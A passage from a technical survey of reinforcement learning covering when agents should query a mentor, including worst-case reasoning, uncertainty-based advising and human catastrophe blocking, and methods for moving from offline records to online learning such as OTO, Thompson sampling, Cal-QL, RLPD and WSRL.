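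The theorem requires the agent to have a single probability for each possibility, update these probabilities in the standard way and maximise expected value. It also requires that getting the information doesn't change any of the payoffs. Bradley and Steele give the example of a friend who offers to reveal the ending of a novel, which would change the payoff by making the book less enjoyable. The theorem is about the average over all possible answers, so a particular answer can still do harm, as when the 90% mentor wrongly recommends C.

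### When a pessimist prefers not to look

An agent that considers a set of probability distributions and plans for the worst one doesn't meet the first condition. It may even give up reward to avoid free information.

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and covers it. There is also some unrelated event about which the agent knows nothing, so its probability *p* could be anything from 0 to 1. The agent can have a sure 0.4, or take a bet that pays 1 if the coin matches the event, meaning that it shows heads and the event happens, or tails and the event doesn't. The bet wins with probability

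½ × p + ½ × (1 − p) = ½,

whatever p is. Its worst-case value is 0.5, so the agent takes the bet.

Now suppose the agent can look at the coin before choosing. If the coin shows heads, the bet wins only if the event happens, and p might be 0. If it shows tails, the bet wins only if the event doesn't happen, and p might be 1. The bet's worst-case value is 0 either way, so the agent takes the sure 0.4. An agent that foresees this values the situation at 0.4 if it looks and 0.5 if it doesn't, so it would give up as much as 0.1 in reward to avoid seeing the coin.

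The example is a variant of one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*. Philosophers call the effect *dilation* because, whichever way the coin landed, the probability widens from one half to the whole range from 0 to 1.

Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, describe a more practical case. A doctor has to decide whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis, and learns the patient's address. Tuberculosis may be more common in some neighbourhoods, but the doctor doesn't know which. Suppose that a third of such patients have tuberculosis. A doctor who ignores the address and always diagnoses flu is wrong a third of the time. A doctor who uses the address and plans for the worst case has to allow for any probability of tuberculosis, so the best strategy is to choose at random, which is wrong half the time. Grünwald and Halpern prove that ignoring the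 address gives the best worst-case result when, as here, the doctor knows nothing about how address and disease are related.

The agent with the coin could also plan in advance to take the bet whatever the coin shows. That plan has a worst-case value of 0.5, but an agent that reasons from the worst case will abandon it after seeing the coin. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2014) models such decisions as a game against a bookie and concludes that the right decision depends on which game the agent is playing. Sticking to the plan wins half the time if the bookie has to fix p before the toss. If the bookie can choose p after seeing the coin, the bet is worthless and the agent should take the 0.4.

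Bradley and Steele favour a more permissive rule, which excludes an option only if another does better under every probability in the set. They prove that this rule never requires an agent to pay to avoid free information, although it sometimes permits the agent to do so.

Worst-case reasoning can also make a useful answer look worthless. In the example with arms A and C, the worst case is that C is bad, and then the answer doesn't change what the learner does. A worst-case reasoner would therefore give up no reward to ask, even though the answer is worth 0.6 on average. In "Heaven or Hell" the same reasoner would give up almost any amount of reward to ask, because a reliable answer raises its worst case from permanent Hell to permanent Heaven. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent may ask in both situations, because its rule for asking compares its worst-case value with the value for a randomly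 drawn world and mentor, which may be much higher.

### Asking when uncertainty is high

To calculate the value of an answer, an agent has to predict what the mentor might say and how each reply would affect its later rewards. In many methods, the agent skips this calculation and asks whenever it is uncertain enough.

*Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2020) proposes such a method, called RCMP. The agent's neural network has several output layers, or *heads*, each of which separately estimates the value of every action. The agent's uncertainty about a state is the variance of these estimates across the heads, averaged over the actions. If this uncertainty exceeds a fixed threshold and the mentor is available, the agent does what the mentor suggests. It learns from the resulting reward in the usual way, so it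 can eventually outperform the mentor.

Da Silva and colleagues first tested RCMP in a small grid world, where the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for falling into a hole. The mentor followed the optimal policy and could give up to 700 steps of advice. RCMP learned faster than an agent without advice and did better than one that asked at random times. It performed as well as *importance advising*, in which the mentor watches every step and intervenes when its own value estimates for the best and worst actions are far apart. That rule accounts for how much is at stake, but not for what the learner already knows. Importance advising used all 700 steps, whereas RCMP stopped asking earlier.

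In the video game Pong, with a trained agent as the mentor, RCMP earned more reward than all three alternatives and used less advice than the other two advised agents. This evidence is weaker because it comes from 20 runs and the published confidence intervals are only at the 60% level.

The threshold was about 0.1 in both tests. A fixed threshold is awkward because the variance depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying all the rewards by ten would increase the variance a hundredfold, and the agent would ask far more often even though the task was the same.

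Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, avoid this by having the agent ask when its uncertainty is above a chosen percentile of its recent levels. The agent learns to cross junctions without traffic lights in CARLA, a driving simulator. It controls only the car's acceleration, while a separate program steers. The percentile threshold adapts to any scale of uncertainty, but an agent whose uncertainty has stopped falling keeps asking at much the same rate, however confident it has become. With the threshold at the 90th percentile, it would still ask at roughly a tenth of the steps where it was free to do so.

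The agent asks the mentor for help with aleatoric uncertainty as well as epistemic uncertainty. The agent can't learn from more data whether a car is hidden behind a building at a particular moment, so this uncertainty is aleatoric from its point of view. The mentor in this study is a rule-based program that has the position of every vehicle, so its advice can still help.

After asking, the agent follows the mentor for a fixed number of steps and then can't ask again for another fixed number. Abouelazm and colleagues also limited the share of training steps in which advice was available. The table gives the share of crossings that succeeded in tests at new junctions without the mentor.

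| Training | Dense traffic | Maximum traffic |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| 1 step of advice, 1 step without, 50% limit | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| 5 steps of advice, 5 without, 25% limit | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| 5 steps of advice, 5 without, 50% limit | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| 5 steps of advice, 5 without, 75% limit | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| The same, but the agent may stop following early | 0.72 | 0.59 |

Single steps of advice did not help, perhaps because one step doesn't demonstrate a whole manoeuvre. With the 75% limit, the agent did worse than with no advice, which Abouelazm and colleagues attribute to relying too much on the mentor. The agent regained most of the lost performance when it could stop following the mentor once its own action looked better. The harm from advice doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because the agent had to follow the advice it received and missed the chance to practise on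 its own.

The improvement over no advice is modest compared with the variation between runs. The standard deviations are mostly between 0.03 and 0.09, and each setting had only three training runs. Abouelazm and colleagues also identified the best setting from these same test results, which probably makes it look slightly better than it is.

After training, the agent can no longer ask, but it can still play safe. Abouelazm and colleagues made the car brake to a stop whenever its aleatoric uncertainty exceeded the 90th percentile of the levels in a separate set of drives. This raised the success rate in dense traffic to 0.76.

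### Asking when the answer is worth its price

High uncertainty doesn't always make an answer valuable. Suppose one of RCMP's heads values turning left at 2 and turning right at 1, while another values them at 10 and 9. The variance is 16, far above the threshold, but both heads rate left higher by 1. If the mentor also says left, the agent gains nothing by asking.

Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026), in *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating*, propose a rule that estimates the value of the answer itself. Their mentor is a language model, and each call to it has a price c. Before each possible call, the agent does the following:

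1. Predict the replies that the mentor might give and how likely each one is.
2. For each reply, work out what the agent would do next, which may be to reject the advice, and estimate the reward that would follow.
3. Average these estimates and subtract the estimated reward without asking. The result is the estimated value of the call.
4. Subtract a margin of error β, and ask only if the remainder is at least c.

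The agent is thus pessimistic about the value of asking. If it estimates the value at 0.16 with a margin of 0.05, it asks only when the price is 0.11 or less.

If β bounds the error, every call the agent makes is worth at least its price. The agent may skip a worthwhile call, but only if the call's estimated value is below c + β. Its true value is then below c + 2β, so skipping it loses less than 2β. This guarantee doesn't account for a limited budget, where a call made now may use up budget that would have been more useful later.

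Shihab and colleagues tested the rule in BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds where an agent follows written instructions. The mentors were two small language models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. These are the results for the smaller model on a task where the agent has to go to an object, averaged over 20 runs of 60 episodes.

| Rule | Average reward | Calls per run |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0.093 | 0 |
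| Always ask | 0.056 | 3,408 |
| Ask when uncertain | 0.087 | 557 |
| Ask when the value exceeds the price | 0.122 | 75 |

Always asking did worst because the mentor was often wrong and its advice replaced the choices of an agent that was improving. Asking by value raised the average reward by 0.029 (±0.016). The larger model gave nearly the same result with 82 calls. On another task the rule gave no measurable improvement, and it did not prevent the agent from making about 60 calls per run for advice that was useless there.

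The agent did make fewer calls as the price rose. In a separate test on the first task, it made 4.16 calls per episode when calls were free, 0.56 at a price of 0.01 and none at 0.05.

To test whether the agent benefited from choosing the right moments or just from asking rarely, Shihab and colleagues gave other agents the same number of calls. Asking by value did no better, within the margin of error, than using up the calls early in training, and it beat calls at random times in only one of four comparisons. In a simple artificial problem where they could measure the true value of each call, the rule captured 47% of the possible gain with 0.12 calls per episode, whereas an agent that always asked made 7.8. The rule therefore works when the agent can estimate the value of an answer well, but these tests don't show that it can do so with a real language model.

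The margin of error was also a problem. A margin large enough to satisfy the theorem came to about 2.14, which is more than any answer could be worth, so the agent never asked. Shihab and colleagues instead used a margin of about 0.002. When the answer would have been useful, that margin covered the true error only about half the time.

After receiving advice, the agent applies a second check and follows the advice only if the lower bound on the advised action's value is close to the highest upper bound of any action. When Shihab and colleagues corrupted some replies, the check let through 47% of the wrong advice and 65% of the correct advice. With half the replies corrupted, average reward was slightly higher without the check, because the check blocked so much correct advice.

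### The price of constant supervision

In all these methods the agent decides when to ask, so it has to detect that it needs help. A mentor who watches every step can intervene when the agent misses a danger, but this takes far more of the mentor's time.

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, measured the human time needed for oversight in Atari games. For the first four and a half hours of training, a person watched every frame and blocked any action that would have caused a catastrophe. A neural network then learned to imitate these decisions and took over. There were no catastrophes in Pong, where moving the paddle too near the bottom of the screen counted as one, or in Space Invaders, where shooting one's own barriers did. In Road Runner, where losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe, the rate fell from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001.

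Agents that received a large penalty for each catastrophe, but weren't blocked by anyone, never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, the network gradually forgot how bad they were, so the agent had to cause more of them to relearn it.

When a network is trained to replace the mentor, people do the supervision once and the network can be reused. The network trained on Pong also protected agents of other designs, including one that had been rewarded for causing catastrophes. But Saunders and colleagues estimate that their method would require years of human time for some other Atari games. If training a reliable replacement takes 1,000 examples of catastrophic actions, and one occurs every 10,000 frames, the overseer has to watch ten million frames.

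### A few queries in place of exponentially many trials

So far, a query has saved at most a few bad trials or one disaster, but in some problems it can save far more. Suppose a lock has 30 two-position switches and gives a reward only when all of them are set correctly. An agent using trial and error may need to try more than a billion combinations. If an expert names one wrongly set switch per query, the agent can open the lock with at most 30 queries.

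Amortila, Jiang and colleagues prove in *A Few Expert Queries Suffices for Sample-Efficient RL with Resets* (2022) that an expert can make this kind of difference in a large class of problems. They assume that *d* known features describe each state and that a state's value under the expert's policy is a weighted sum of its features, with weights the agent doesn't know. Earlier work had shown that, without an expert, the number of trials needed under this assumption can grow exponentially with the number of features or steps, so the assumption alone doesn't make learning practical.

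Their algorithm, DELPHI, combines optimism with asking:

1. Among all the weights that fit the expert's answers so far, choose those that give the starting state the highest value.
2. In each state, try every action repeatedly. Take one whose reward plus the estimated value of the next state matches, on average, the estimated value of the present state.
3. If no action matches, ask the expert what to do. Try the expert's action, discard all weights that don't fit the result and return to step 1.
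4. If many attempts at the task go by without such a mismatch, stop and keep the current policy.

When DELPHI stops, the estimated value of the starting state is close to what the policy earns. The correct weights were always among the candidates, and the algorithm chose the highest estimate, so the policy is about as good as the expert's.

The agent makes few queries because each answer gives a linear equation that the correct weights must satisfy. The current weights satisfy all the earlier equations but not the new one, so the new equation isn't a combination of the earlier ones. There can be at most d + 1 such equations if the agent measures the averages exactly. With estimated averages, the number of queries has order d log(B/ε), where B is an upper bound on the size of the weights and ε is the loss the agent will accept. This number doesn't depend on the number of steps in the task.

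Amortila and colleagues also construct problems much like the lock and show that any method with a reasonable number of trials needs at least about √d queries on them. Whether the true minimum is closer to √d or d is an open question.

DELPHI must be able to return to the state it has just left and try again. This is easy in a simulator, but being able to return means that no trial can do lasting harm, so the theorem doesn't apply to problems like "Heaven or Hell".

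The number of trials is no longer exponential, but it can still be enormous, since it is of order d²H⁵AB⁴/ε⁴. With d = 20 features, H = 10 steps, A = 4 actions, B = 10 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors in the number of trials, DELPHI needs about 90 queries and 16 quadrillion trials. According to Amortila and colleagues, earlier methods that imitate the expert need on the order of dH⁴/ε² queries, which is 20 million here. Going by these bounds, DELPHI is the better choice only if avoiding one query is worth running at least about 800 million trials.

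## From recorded data to live interaction: the theory of switching

A company might have used one program to choose advertisements for years and now have several new programs available. It can learn from its large set of past records and from new interactions. Sentenac and colleagues study how a learner in this position should choose. An optimistic learner may explore too much when few rounds remain, while a pessimistic learner may explore too little when many rounds remain.

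### The best arm and the behaviour policy

Sentenac and colleagues measure regret both against the best arm and against the behaviour policy, as in the earlier offline comparison. The behaviour policy is often the system already in use, so its owner will want to know whether a replacement could do worse.

Suppose the records contain 10,000 trials of one arm and 100 of another, and one round remains. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the pessimistic learner falls short of the behaviour policy by at most

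(√10,000 + √100) / 10,100 ≈ 0.011,

which is the average of the two widths, weighted by the number of trials. The optimistic learner may pull the arm with 100 trials, so its bound is that arm's width, 1/√100 = 0.1. The table extends the comparison to as many rounds as there are records, and to a hundred times as many. It gives bounds on total regret without constants or logarithms.

| Rounds | Optimism, against best arm | Pessimism, against best arm | Optimism, against behaviour policy | Pessimism, against behaviour policy |
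|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.011 |
| 10,100 | 140 | 1,010 | 140 | 110 |
| 1,010,000 | 1,400 | 101,000 | 1,400 | 11,000 |

With K arms and T rounds, the bound for optimism grows like √(KT) when T is large, as it does without records, while the bounds for pessimism grow in proportion to T. In the middle row, the difference between 140 and 110 is too small to be meaningful because the bounds leave out constants.

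Whether optimism or pessimism has the better bounds depends on how evenly the records cover the arms. If each arm was tried equally often, optimism's bounds are at least as good as pessimism's against both the best arm and the behaviour policy, for any number of rounds. If the records are uneven and there are few rounds, pessimism's bounds are better against the behaviour policy and no worse against the best arm. These bounds describe worst cases, and for optimism against the behaviour policy, the upper and lower bounds are still far apart for some datasets.

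When a learner is compared only with the best arm, optimism's worst-case performance is within logarithmic factors of the best possible at every horizon. The worst-case argument for switching therefore depends on also comparing the learner with the behaviour policy.

### An exploration budget

Sentenac and colleagues' algorithm, OTO (offline-to-online), lets the learner be optimistic only while it can afford to be. Let β be the bound on the pessimistic learner's loss per round against the behaviour policy, and let α be a number that someone chooses in advance. (This α is zero or more, and is separate from the α in the index rule.) OTO first sets a *safe level*, which is the highest lower bound in the records minus αβ. In each round, it then adds up three amounts:

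- for every past optimistic pull, the present lower bound of that arm minus the safe level
- the same difference for the arm that optimism would pull now
- αβ for every past pessimistic pull and for every round still to come after this one.

If the total is positive, OTO pulls the optimistic arm, and otherwise it pulls the pessimistic one. A pessimistic pull is always worth at least αβ more than the safe level, which offsets possible losses from exploration. This holds because the algorithm keeps the highest lower bound it has found for each arm.

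In the earlier table of three arms, with widths of 1/√n, β is 0.126. With α at 1, the safe level is 0.424, which is A's lower bound of 0.55 minus 0.126. Suppose there are ten rounds and the pulls of C alternate between success and failure, as before.

| Round | C's lower bound | Budget | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.71 | C, succeeds |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.46 | C, fails |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.07 | C, succeeds |
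| 4 | 0.19 | −0.17 | A |

OTO then pulls A until the end. A pessimistic pull doesn't raise the budget here, because OTO counted that round's αβ in advance. With 100 rounds, the budget would start at 12, enough for many more trials of C and later of B. With fewer than five rounds, OTO would never try C.

When OTO knows the horizon, it explores at the beginning and switches to the safe arm if exploring doesn't help. This is the reverse of moving gradually from pessimism to optimism.

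A smaller α makes the learner more cautious. At 0.2, it needs at least 22 rounds before it will try C, and at zero it is always pessimistic. A very large α makes it behave like the optimistic rule.

If the number of rounds is unknown, OTO assumes a horizon of two rounds and doubles it each time the run goes past it. Each doubling adds credit for the new rounds and can lead OTO to explore again. In the example, with α at 1, OTO pulls A four times and first tries C in round 5, when the assumed horizon rises to eight.

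### What the budget guarantees

OTO's theorem gives two guarantees for a run whose length is known in advance, and both hold with high probability. By the end of the run, the learner has earned at most (1 + α)β less per round, on average, than the behaviour policy would have. Its total shortfall against the best arm is also little more than the optimistic rule's might be, apart from an extra term of order K/(αβ) that grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

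The first part holds because the algorithm never makes an optimistic pull that would exceed the budget. The safe level is at most (1 + α)β below the behaviour policy's average reward. The optimistic pulls' total shortfall below the safe level can't exceed what the pessimistic pulls have saved, so adding up both kinds of pull gives the bound. This bound applies at the end of the run, and the learner can be further behind early on because it explores first. When the horizon is unknown, the bound is (1 + 2α)β per round and holds throughout the run.

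For the second part, the proof shows that either there are few pessimistic pulls or each one loses little reward. The limit on their number is inversely proportional to the gap between the best arm and the safe level, and each pull loses at most that gap.

For the two arms above, with α = 1 and about a million rounds, the bound against the best arm, including logarithms, is about 21,000 for optimism and 760,000 for pessimism. OTO's budget adds about 8,000 to the bound for optimism.

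*Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Bandits* (Chandak, Kitamura and Tan, 2026) extends the method to actions described by d numbers, where the expected reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. The bounds then depend on d instead of the number of actions. The learner's allowance for exploration doesn't count future rounds, so it starts pessimistically and explores only with the allowance it has built up. In simulations with 100 actions and records covering only ten poor ones, it followed the pessimistic learner at first and later explored successfully. When the records included the best action, pure pessimism did best. The theory assumes that whoever collected the records decided in advance how many times to try each action, which rules out records from a system that was learning as it collected them.

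### Simulated arms and real advertisements

Sentenac and colleagues tested OTO on 20 arms, with 200 recorded trials for each of the first ten and none for the rest. In one version, the recorded arms succeed half the time and the others a quarter of the time. A pessimistic learner loses nothing, since it picks a recorded arm and all ten are equally good. In the other version, one unrecorded arm succeeds 75% of the time, so the pessimistic learner loses an average of 0.25 per round.

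Over 200 rounds, pessimism beat optimism in both versions, because optimism had too little time to benefit from finding the better arm. Over 2,000 rounds, optimism clearly won when that arm existed. OTO always began optimistically. It switched to the safe choice in the three cases where pessimism was better, and never switched in the fourth. Without being given the horizon, it did worse in that fourth case, because it kept returning to the safe arm early on.

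A second test used real records of mobile advertisements. Each arm was a program that picked one of ten advertisements, and the reward was 1 if the user clicked. The researchers trained six new programs on records of the first program's choices. All six predicted clicks better than the first program on a held-out part of those records (errors of 0.57 to 0.58 against 0.67), but worse on an unbiased sample (0.64 to 1.06 against 0.39). A company that chose a program by its error on the records would have replaced the first program with a worse one.

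The researchers also trained one program that was better than the existing one. When it was among the options, pessimism earned more over 3,000 rounds and optimism earned more over 300,000. When the existing program was the best option, pessimism earned more at both lengths. With α at 0.3 or 1, OTO came close to the better rule in all four cases.

### Sampling instead of switching

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Bayesian Design Principles for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* that the learner should use Thompson sampling instead of moving between pessimism and optimism. The recorded data determine the learner's initial beliefs.

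The argument builds on the earlier bounds, which depend on the chosen arm's width for an optimistic learner and the best arm's width for a pessimistic one. Thompson sampling pulls each arm with the probability it assigns to that arm being the best. If these probabilities are correct, the two widths are equal on average, so Thompson sampling gets both guarantees.

In the earlier example, A always pays 0.6 and C has a 20% chance of paying 0.9 instead of 0.4. With one round left, Thompson sampling tries C only a fifth of the time, so it earns 0.58 on average, compared with 0.60 for pessimism and 0.50 for optimism. Over 100 rounds it earns an average of 65.60, compared with 60 for pessimism and 65.84 for optimism. In both cases it does nearly as well as the better of the other two rules, without knowing how many rounds remain.

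For problems with many steps and linear values, Hu and colleagues give a bound on average regret that is proportional to

√(N/C + T) − √(N/C),

where N is the number of records, T is the number of online steps and C measures how poorly the records cover the policies that might be optimal. If N/C is 10,000, the expression is 0.005 for one step, 41 for 10,000 steps and 905 for a million. Without records it would be 1, 100 and 1,000. However, the formal version of the theorem holds the learner's beliefs fixed during the interaction, so it doesn't strictly cover a learner that updates them as it goes.

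### Do the two answers conflict?

Hu and colleagues argue that worst-case reasoning can't settle the choice between optimism and pessimism, because a barely tried arm may be good or bad. They therefore judge a learner by its average regret over the problems considered possible. Sentenac and colleagues keep the worst case but add a second benchmark, the behaviour policy, which a learner can match without information about whether the barely tried arm is good. The two theorems are compatible because they give different guarantees.

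The difference matters in the test with 20 arms. Suppose a Thompson sampler starts out believing that every success rate is equally likely. The highest of its ten draws for the unrecorded arms is usually around 0.9, so it pulls one of them first more than 99% of the time. If its beliefs were right, an unrecorded arm would succeed half the time on average, and the learner would do no worse than the behaviour policy. In the version where all the unrecorded arms succeed a quarter of the time, its success rate is 0.25 lower than the behaviour policy's. A designer who thinks the arms went unrecorded because they were bad has to build that into the sampler's initial beliefs. OTO's guarantee doesn't require this judgement, although the designer still has to choose α.

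Hu and colleagues also compared Thompson sampling with switching in an experiment with ten arms, 1,000 records spread evenly across them and 100,000 rounds. Thompson sampling did about as well as pessimism early on and about as well as optimism later. They then tried learners that moved from pessimism to optimism on a fixed timetable, gradually or all at once, and regret rose suddenly whenever optimism began. This is evidence against fixed timetables but not against OTO, whose switches depend on what it has found and how much loss it can accept. Neither paper compares Thompson sampling with OTO.

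The experiment also shows the limits of worst-case bounds. Its records were evenly spread, a case in which Sentenac and colleagues' bounds favour optimism at every horizon, yet optimism did badly at first.

### The fewest new episodes

In some problems, only the final policy matters, not the rewards lost while learning, and the goal is to find that policy with as little new interaction as possible. Researchers usually call this *hybrid reinforcement learning* when the learner combines recorded data with interaction. *Policy Finetuning* (Xie, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) studies a version where the learner has a starting policy instead of a fixed dataset. The learner can run that policy to collect data or explore in any other way.

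One option is to run only the starting policy and then learn pessimistically from the results. For S states and H steps, this takes on the order of

H³SC*/ε²

episodes to come within ε of optimal when ε is small, where C* is the coverage coefficient from earlier. The other is to ignore the starting policy and explore optimistically, which takes on the order of H³SA/ε² episodes for A actions. With 20 states, 10 steps, 10 actions and ε at 0.1, exploring from scratch takes 20 million episodes, leaving out constants and logarithms. Using the starting policy takes 6 million if C* is 3 and 100 million if C* is 50.

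Xie and colleagues prove that no method, including a mixture of the two, can improve on the smaller of the two numbers by more than constant and logarithmic factors if all the learner knows about the starting policy is its C*. A learner that doesn't know C* can give half its episodes to each method and then test the two resulting policies, which takes roughly twice as many episodes as using the better method alone.

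Combining recorded data with exploration can help when the starting policy is good for only part of the task. Suppose a robot's policy reliably gets it to a door but rarely gets the door open. The data then cover the optimal policy's early steps well and its later steps badly, so C* for the whole task is very large even though the policy is useful. Xie and colleagues give a method for starting policies that have good coverage only up to a certain step. It combines data from the policy with optimistic exploration, and in some cases it needs fewer episodes than either approach alone.

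### Records from a different environment

All these guarantees assume that the records come from the environment where the learner will act. If customers' tastes have changed since a company collected its data, more of those records can make the learner more confident in a wrong estimate. If a Thompson sampler starts by assigning almost no probability to the truth, its regret can grow in proportion to T.

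*Sample-Mean Anchored Thompson Sampling for Offline-to-Online Learning with Distribution Shift* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) protects against misleading records by taking the median of three numbers for each arm: its average reward online, a draw from beliefs based on online results alone, and a draw from beliefs that also use the records. If these are 0.50, 0.70 and 0.52, the learner uses 0.52. If misleading records push the last number to 0.95, it uses 0.70. The method requires advance knowledge of how far each arm's mean could have moved. Earlier lower bounds show that without some knowledge of the change, no method can always improve on ignoring the records.

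Zhang and Sinclair (2026) study problems with many steps in *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs*. The probability of each next state is a weighted sum of known functions, and the learner has to find the weights. Their algorithm keeps two sets of plausible weights. One is based only on online data. The other also uses the recorded data and is widened to allow for the largest possible change in the environment. The learner plans optimistically using only weights in both sets. Useful recorded data shrinks this overlap, and if the data is misleading, the learner still has roughly the guarantee it would have had without it.

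Records reduce regret substantially only if they are plentiful and close to the truth. Ignoring other factors, about a million recorded episodes would reduce regret over 1,000 online episodes from the order of √1,000 to the order of log 1,000, provided that coverage is good and the weights change by at most about 0.001. If coverage is half as good, the records remain useful only if the weights change by at most about half as much.

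This learner is never pessimistic, even about the records. The policy that was best in the old environment may be poor in the new one, so Zhang and Sinclair use the records only to estimate the weights as precisely as possible. They also measure regret only against the optimal policy, so their learner is not required to perform as well as whoever produced the data. In the same year, *A Unified Algorithmic Framework for Hybrid Reinforcement Learning in Tabular MDPs* (2026) studied the same problem for environments with few enough states to list individually, where the change between the old and new environments can be of any size.

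## From recorded data to live interaction: practice with neural networks

Researchers usually train a neural-network agent on the records with a pessimistic method, then continue training it while it interacts, a step called *fine-tuning*. *Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) tested this with four offline methods on a simulated robot that had to pick up an object and put it in the right place. All four began with a score of about 0.5 out of 1. TD3+BC, IQL and AWAC, which stay close to the recorded actions, improved only slowly. CQL, which lowers the estimated values of unrecorded actions, got worse as soon as interaction began and needed many trials to return to its starting score.

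### Estimates on the wrong scale

Offline, only the ranking of the actions matters. If a network underestimates every value by the same amount, its policy is no worse. The scale of the values starts to matter in live interaction, because real rewards correct some estimates before others.

Suppose the network estimates action A at 0.20 when its true value is 0.80, and action B at 0.05 when its true value is 0.40. The pretrained policy therefore takes A. While exploring, the agent tries B once and moves B's estimate halfway towards 0.40, to 0.225. B now has the higher estimate, so the policy switches to B and its expected reward halves. It switches back only when further training has raised A's estimate above B's.

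If the agent had tried A first, A's estimate would have risen to 0.50 and the policy would have stayed the same. But a network makes such estimates for many states, and in some the corrections come in the wrong order. In Nakamoto and colleagues' test, CQL's performance recovered while its estimates rose to the true scale.

Other methods can suffer a similar drop. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL As Online RL Subroutines* (2025) reports that fine-tuning with IQL made the policy worse in almost every case. On Hopper, performance fell sharply at first but ended above its starting level after a million steps.

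### Calibrated values

Nakamoto and colleagues' remedy is to stop CQL from pushing values too low. CQL adds this penalty to its training objective:

average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the recorded actions,

where Q is the estimated value. Cal-QL changes the first term:

average of max(Q, V) over the policy's actions − average Q of the recorded actions.

V is the behaviour policy's value in that state, which the method estimates from the rewards that followed in the records. Once Q is below V, lowering Q further doesn't reduce the penalty, so the penalty stops pushing Q down. The change takes one line of code.

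In the example, suppose the behaviour policy's value is 0.50. Cal-QL then keeps A's estimate at about 0.50 or more, and trials of B can't raise B's estimate above 0.40. The agent could still choose an action with a true value of 0.60 over A for a while, so calibration protects it only against actions worse than the behaviour policy. With neural networks, this protection is only approximate.

The table gives averages over 11 simulated tasks, in which robots walk through mazes, work in a kitchen or handle objects. The worst possible regret is 1. O3F, which explores by choosing actions optimistically, has results for ten of the tasks. SAC (soft actor-critic) is a standard online method that gives the agent a small reward for acting randomly.

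| Method | Score before | Score after | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 42 | 71 | 0.41 |
| CQL, then SAC with no penalty | 42 | 29 | 0.69 |
| IQL | 50 | 69 | 0.38 |
| O3F | 44 | 45 | 0.54 |
| Cal-QL | 44 | 90 | 0.22 |

Cal-QL remains pessimistic during interaction, so its advantage over CQL comes from the scale of its values rather than from a switch to optimism. Removing the penalty at the start of interaction gave poor results on average, but they varied widely. The agent scored 98 in both medium-sized mazes and 0 in both large ones.

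Calibration matters most when the records lack variety. When all the recorded routes through a maze had the same start and goal, CQL's performance fell at the start of interaction and never recovered, whereas Cal-QL's didn't fall. With varied records of a similar maze, the two methods performed about equally well, because CQL's values were already on roughly the right scale. *FORCE* (2026) applies Cal-QL to the first stage of training for robot models that act on images and written instructions.

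### Old and new data in every batch

Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, do without pretraining. Their method, RLPD, starts with untrained networks and learns online from the first step, but half of every training batch comes from the records. It makes three further changes to ordinary SAC:

- It uses *layer normalisation*, which rescales the signals inside a network to a fixed size. The estimated value then can't exceed a limit set by the network's last layer, however unfamiliar the action is.
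- It trains ten value networks instead of two.
- It makes 20 training updates for each step of interaction, so that it learns more from the same data.

Layer normalisation prevents extreme overestimates without penalising unfamiliar actions, so the agent can still try them. It was crucial when recorded data were scarce. For three tasks with a simulated hand, Ball and colleagues kept only 22 human demonstrations out of 500 recorded attempts. RLPD still did better than the best earlier method, but when layer normalisation was removed, it made no progress on any of the tasks.

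RLPD matched or beat the best earlier results on 21 tasks in three groups, and scored 2.5 times as high on one door-opening task. It usually took about 10,000 steps to catch up with pretrained agents. Ball and colleagues warn that the 12 walking and running tasks are a weak test of whether recorded data helps, because online methods can solve them fairly quickly without it.

Some pessimism remains in RLPD. On the hand and locomotion tasks, it learns from the lower of two networks' estimates, as TD3 does. This made the results worse in one of the large mazes, so Ball and colleagues used a single network's estimate for the mazes.

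An agent that starts untrained also has to act badly at first. Nakamoto and colleagues gave Cal-QL RLPD's network design and 20 updates per step, and found that it generally matched or exceeded RLPD's final performance with less regret. The comparison used only three runs per method.

### A warm-up before the switch

Keeping a very large dataset and retraining on it takes a lot of storage and compute, but discarding it can severely hurt the agent's performance. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) removed the old data when interaction began in a kitchen task. The success rates of CQL and IQL fell to nearly zero and never recovered. Cal-QL's success rate also fell, then recovered but hardly rose above its starting level.

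Calibration doesn't prevent this because the network learns each value partly from its estimate for the next state. Suppose a step has a true value of 0.80 and a calibrated estimate of 0.50. It gives no immediate reward and leads to a slightly unfamiliar state, whose estimate is 0.10 because of pessimistic training. An update that moves the step's estimate halfway towards 0.10 lowers it to 0.30, and the preceding step then learns from 0.30. Zhou and colleagues call this a "downward spiral". Old data in each batch slow the spiral by pulling the estimates back towards their earlier values.

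Their method, WSRL, replaces the old data with a small amount of new data:

1. Load the pretrained policy and value networks.
2. Let the policy act for 5,000 steps without changing it.
3. Train both with SAC and no pessimistic penalty, using only the data from these steps and later ones.

The pretrained policy collects the warm-up data, so they resemble the data it was trained on, but they also include the states it now reaches. The networks can use them to correct their estimates before the policy changes much.

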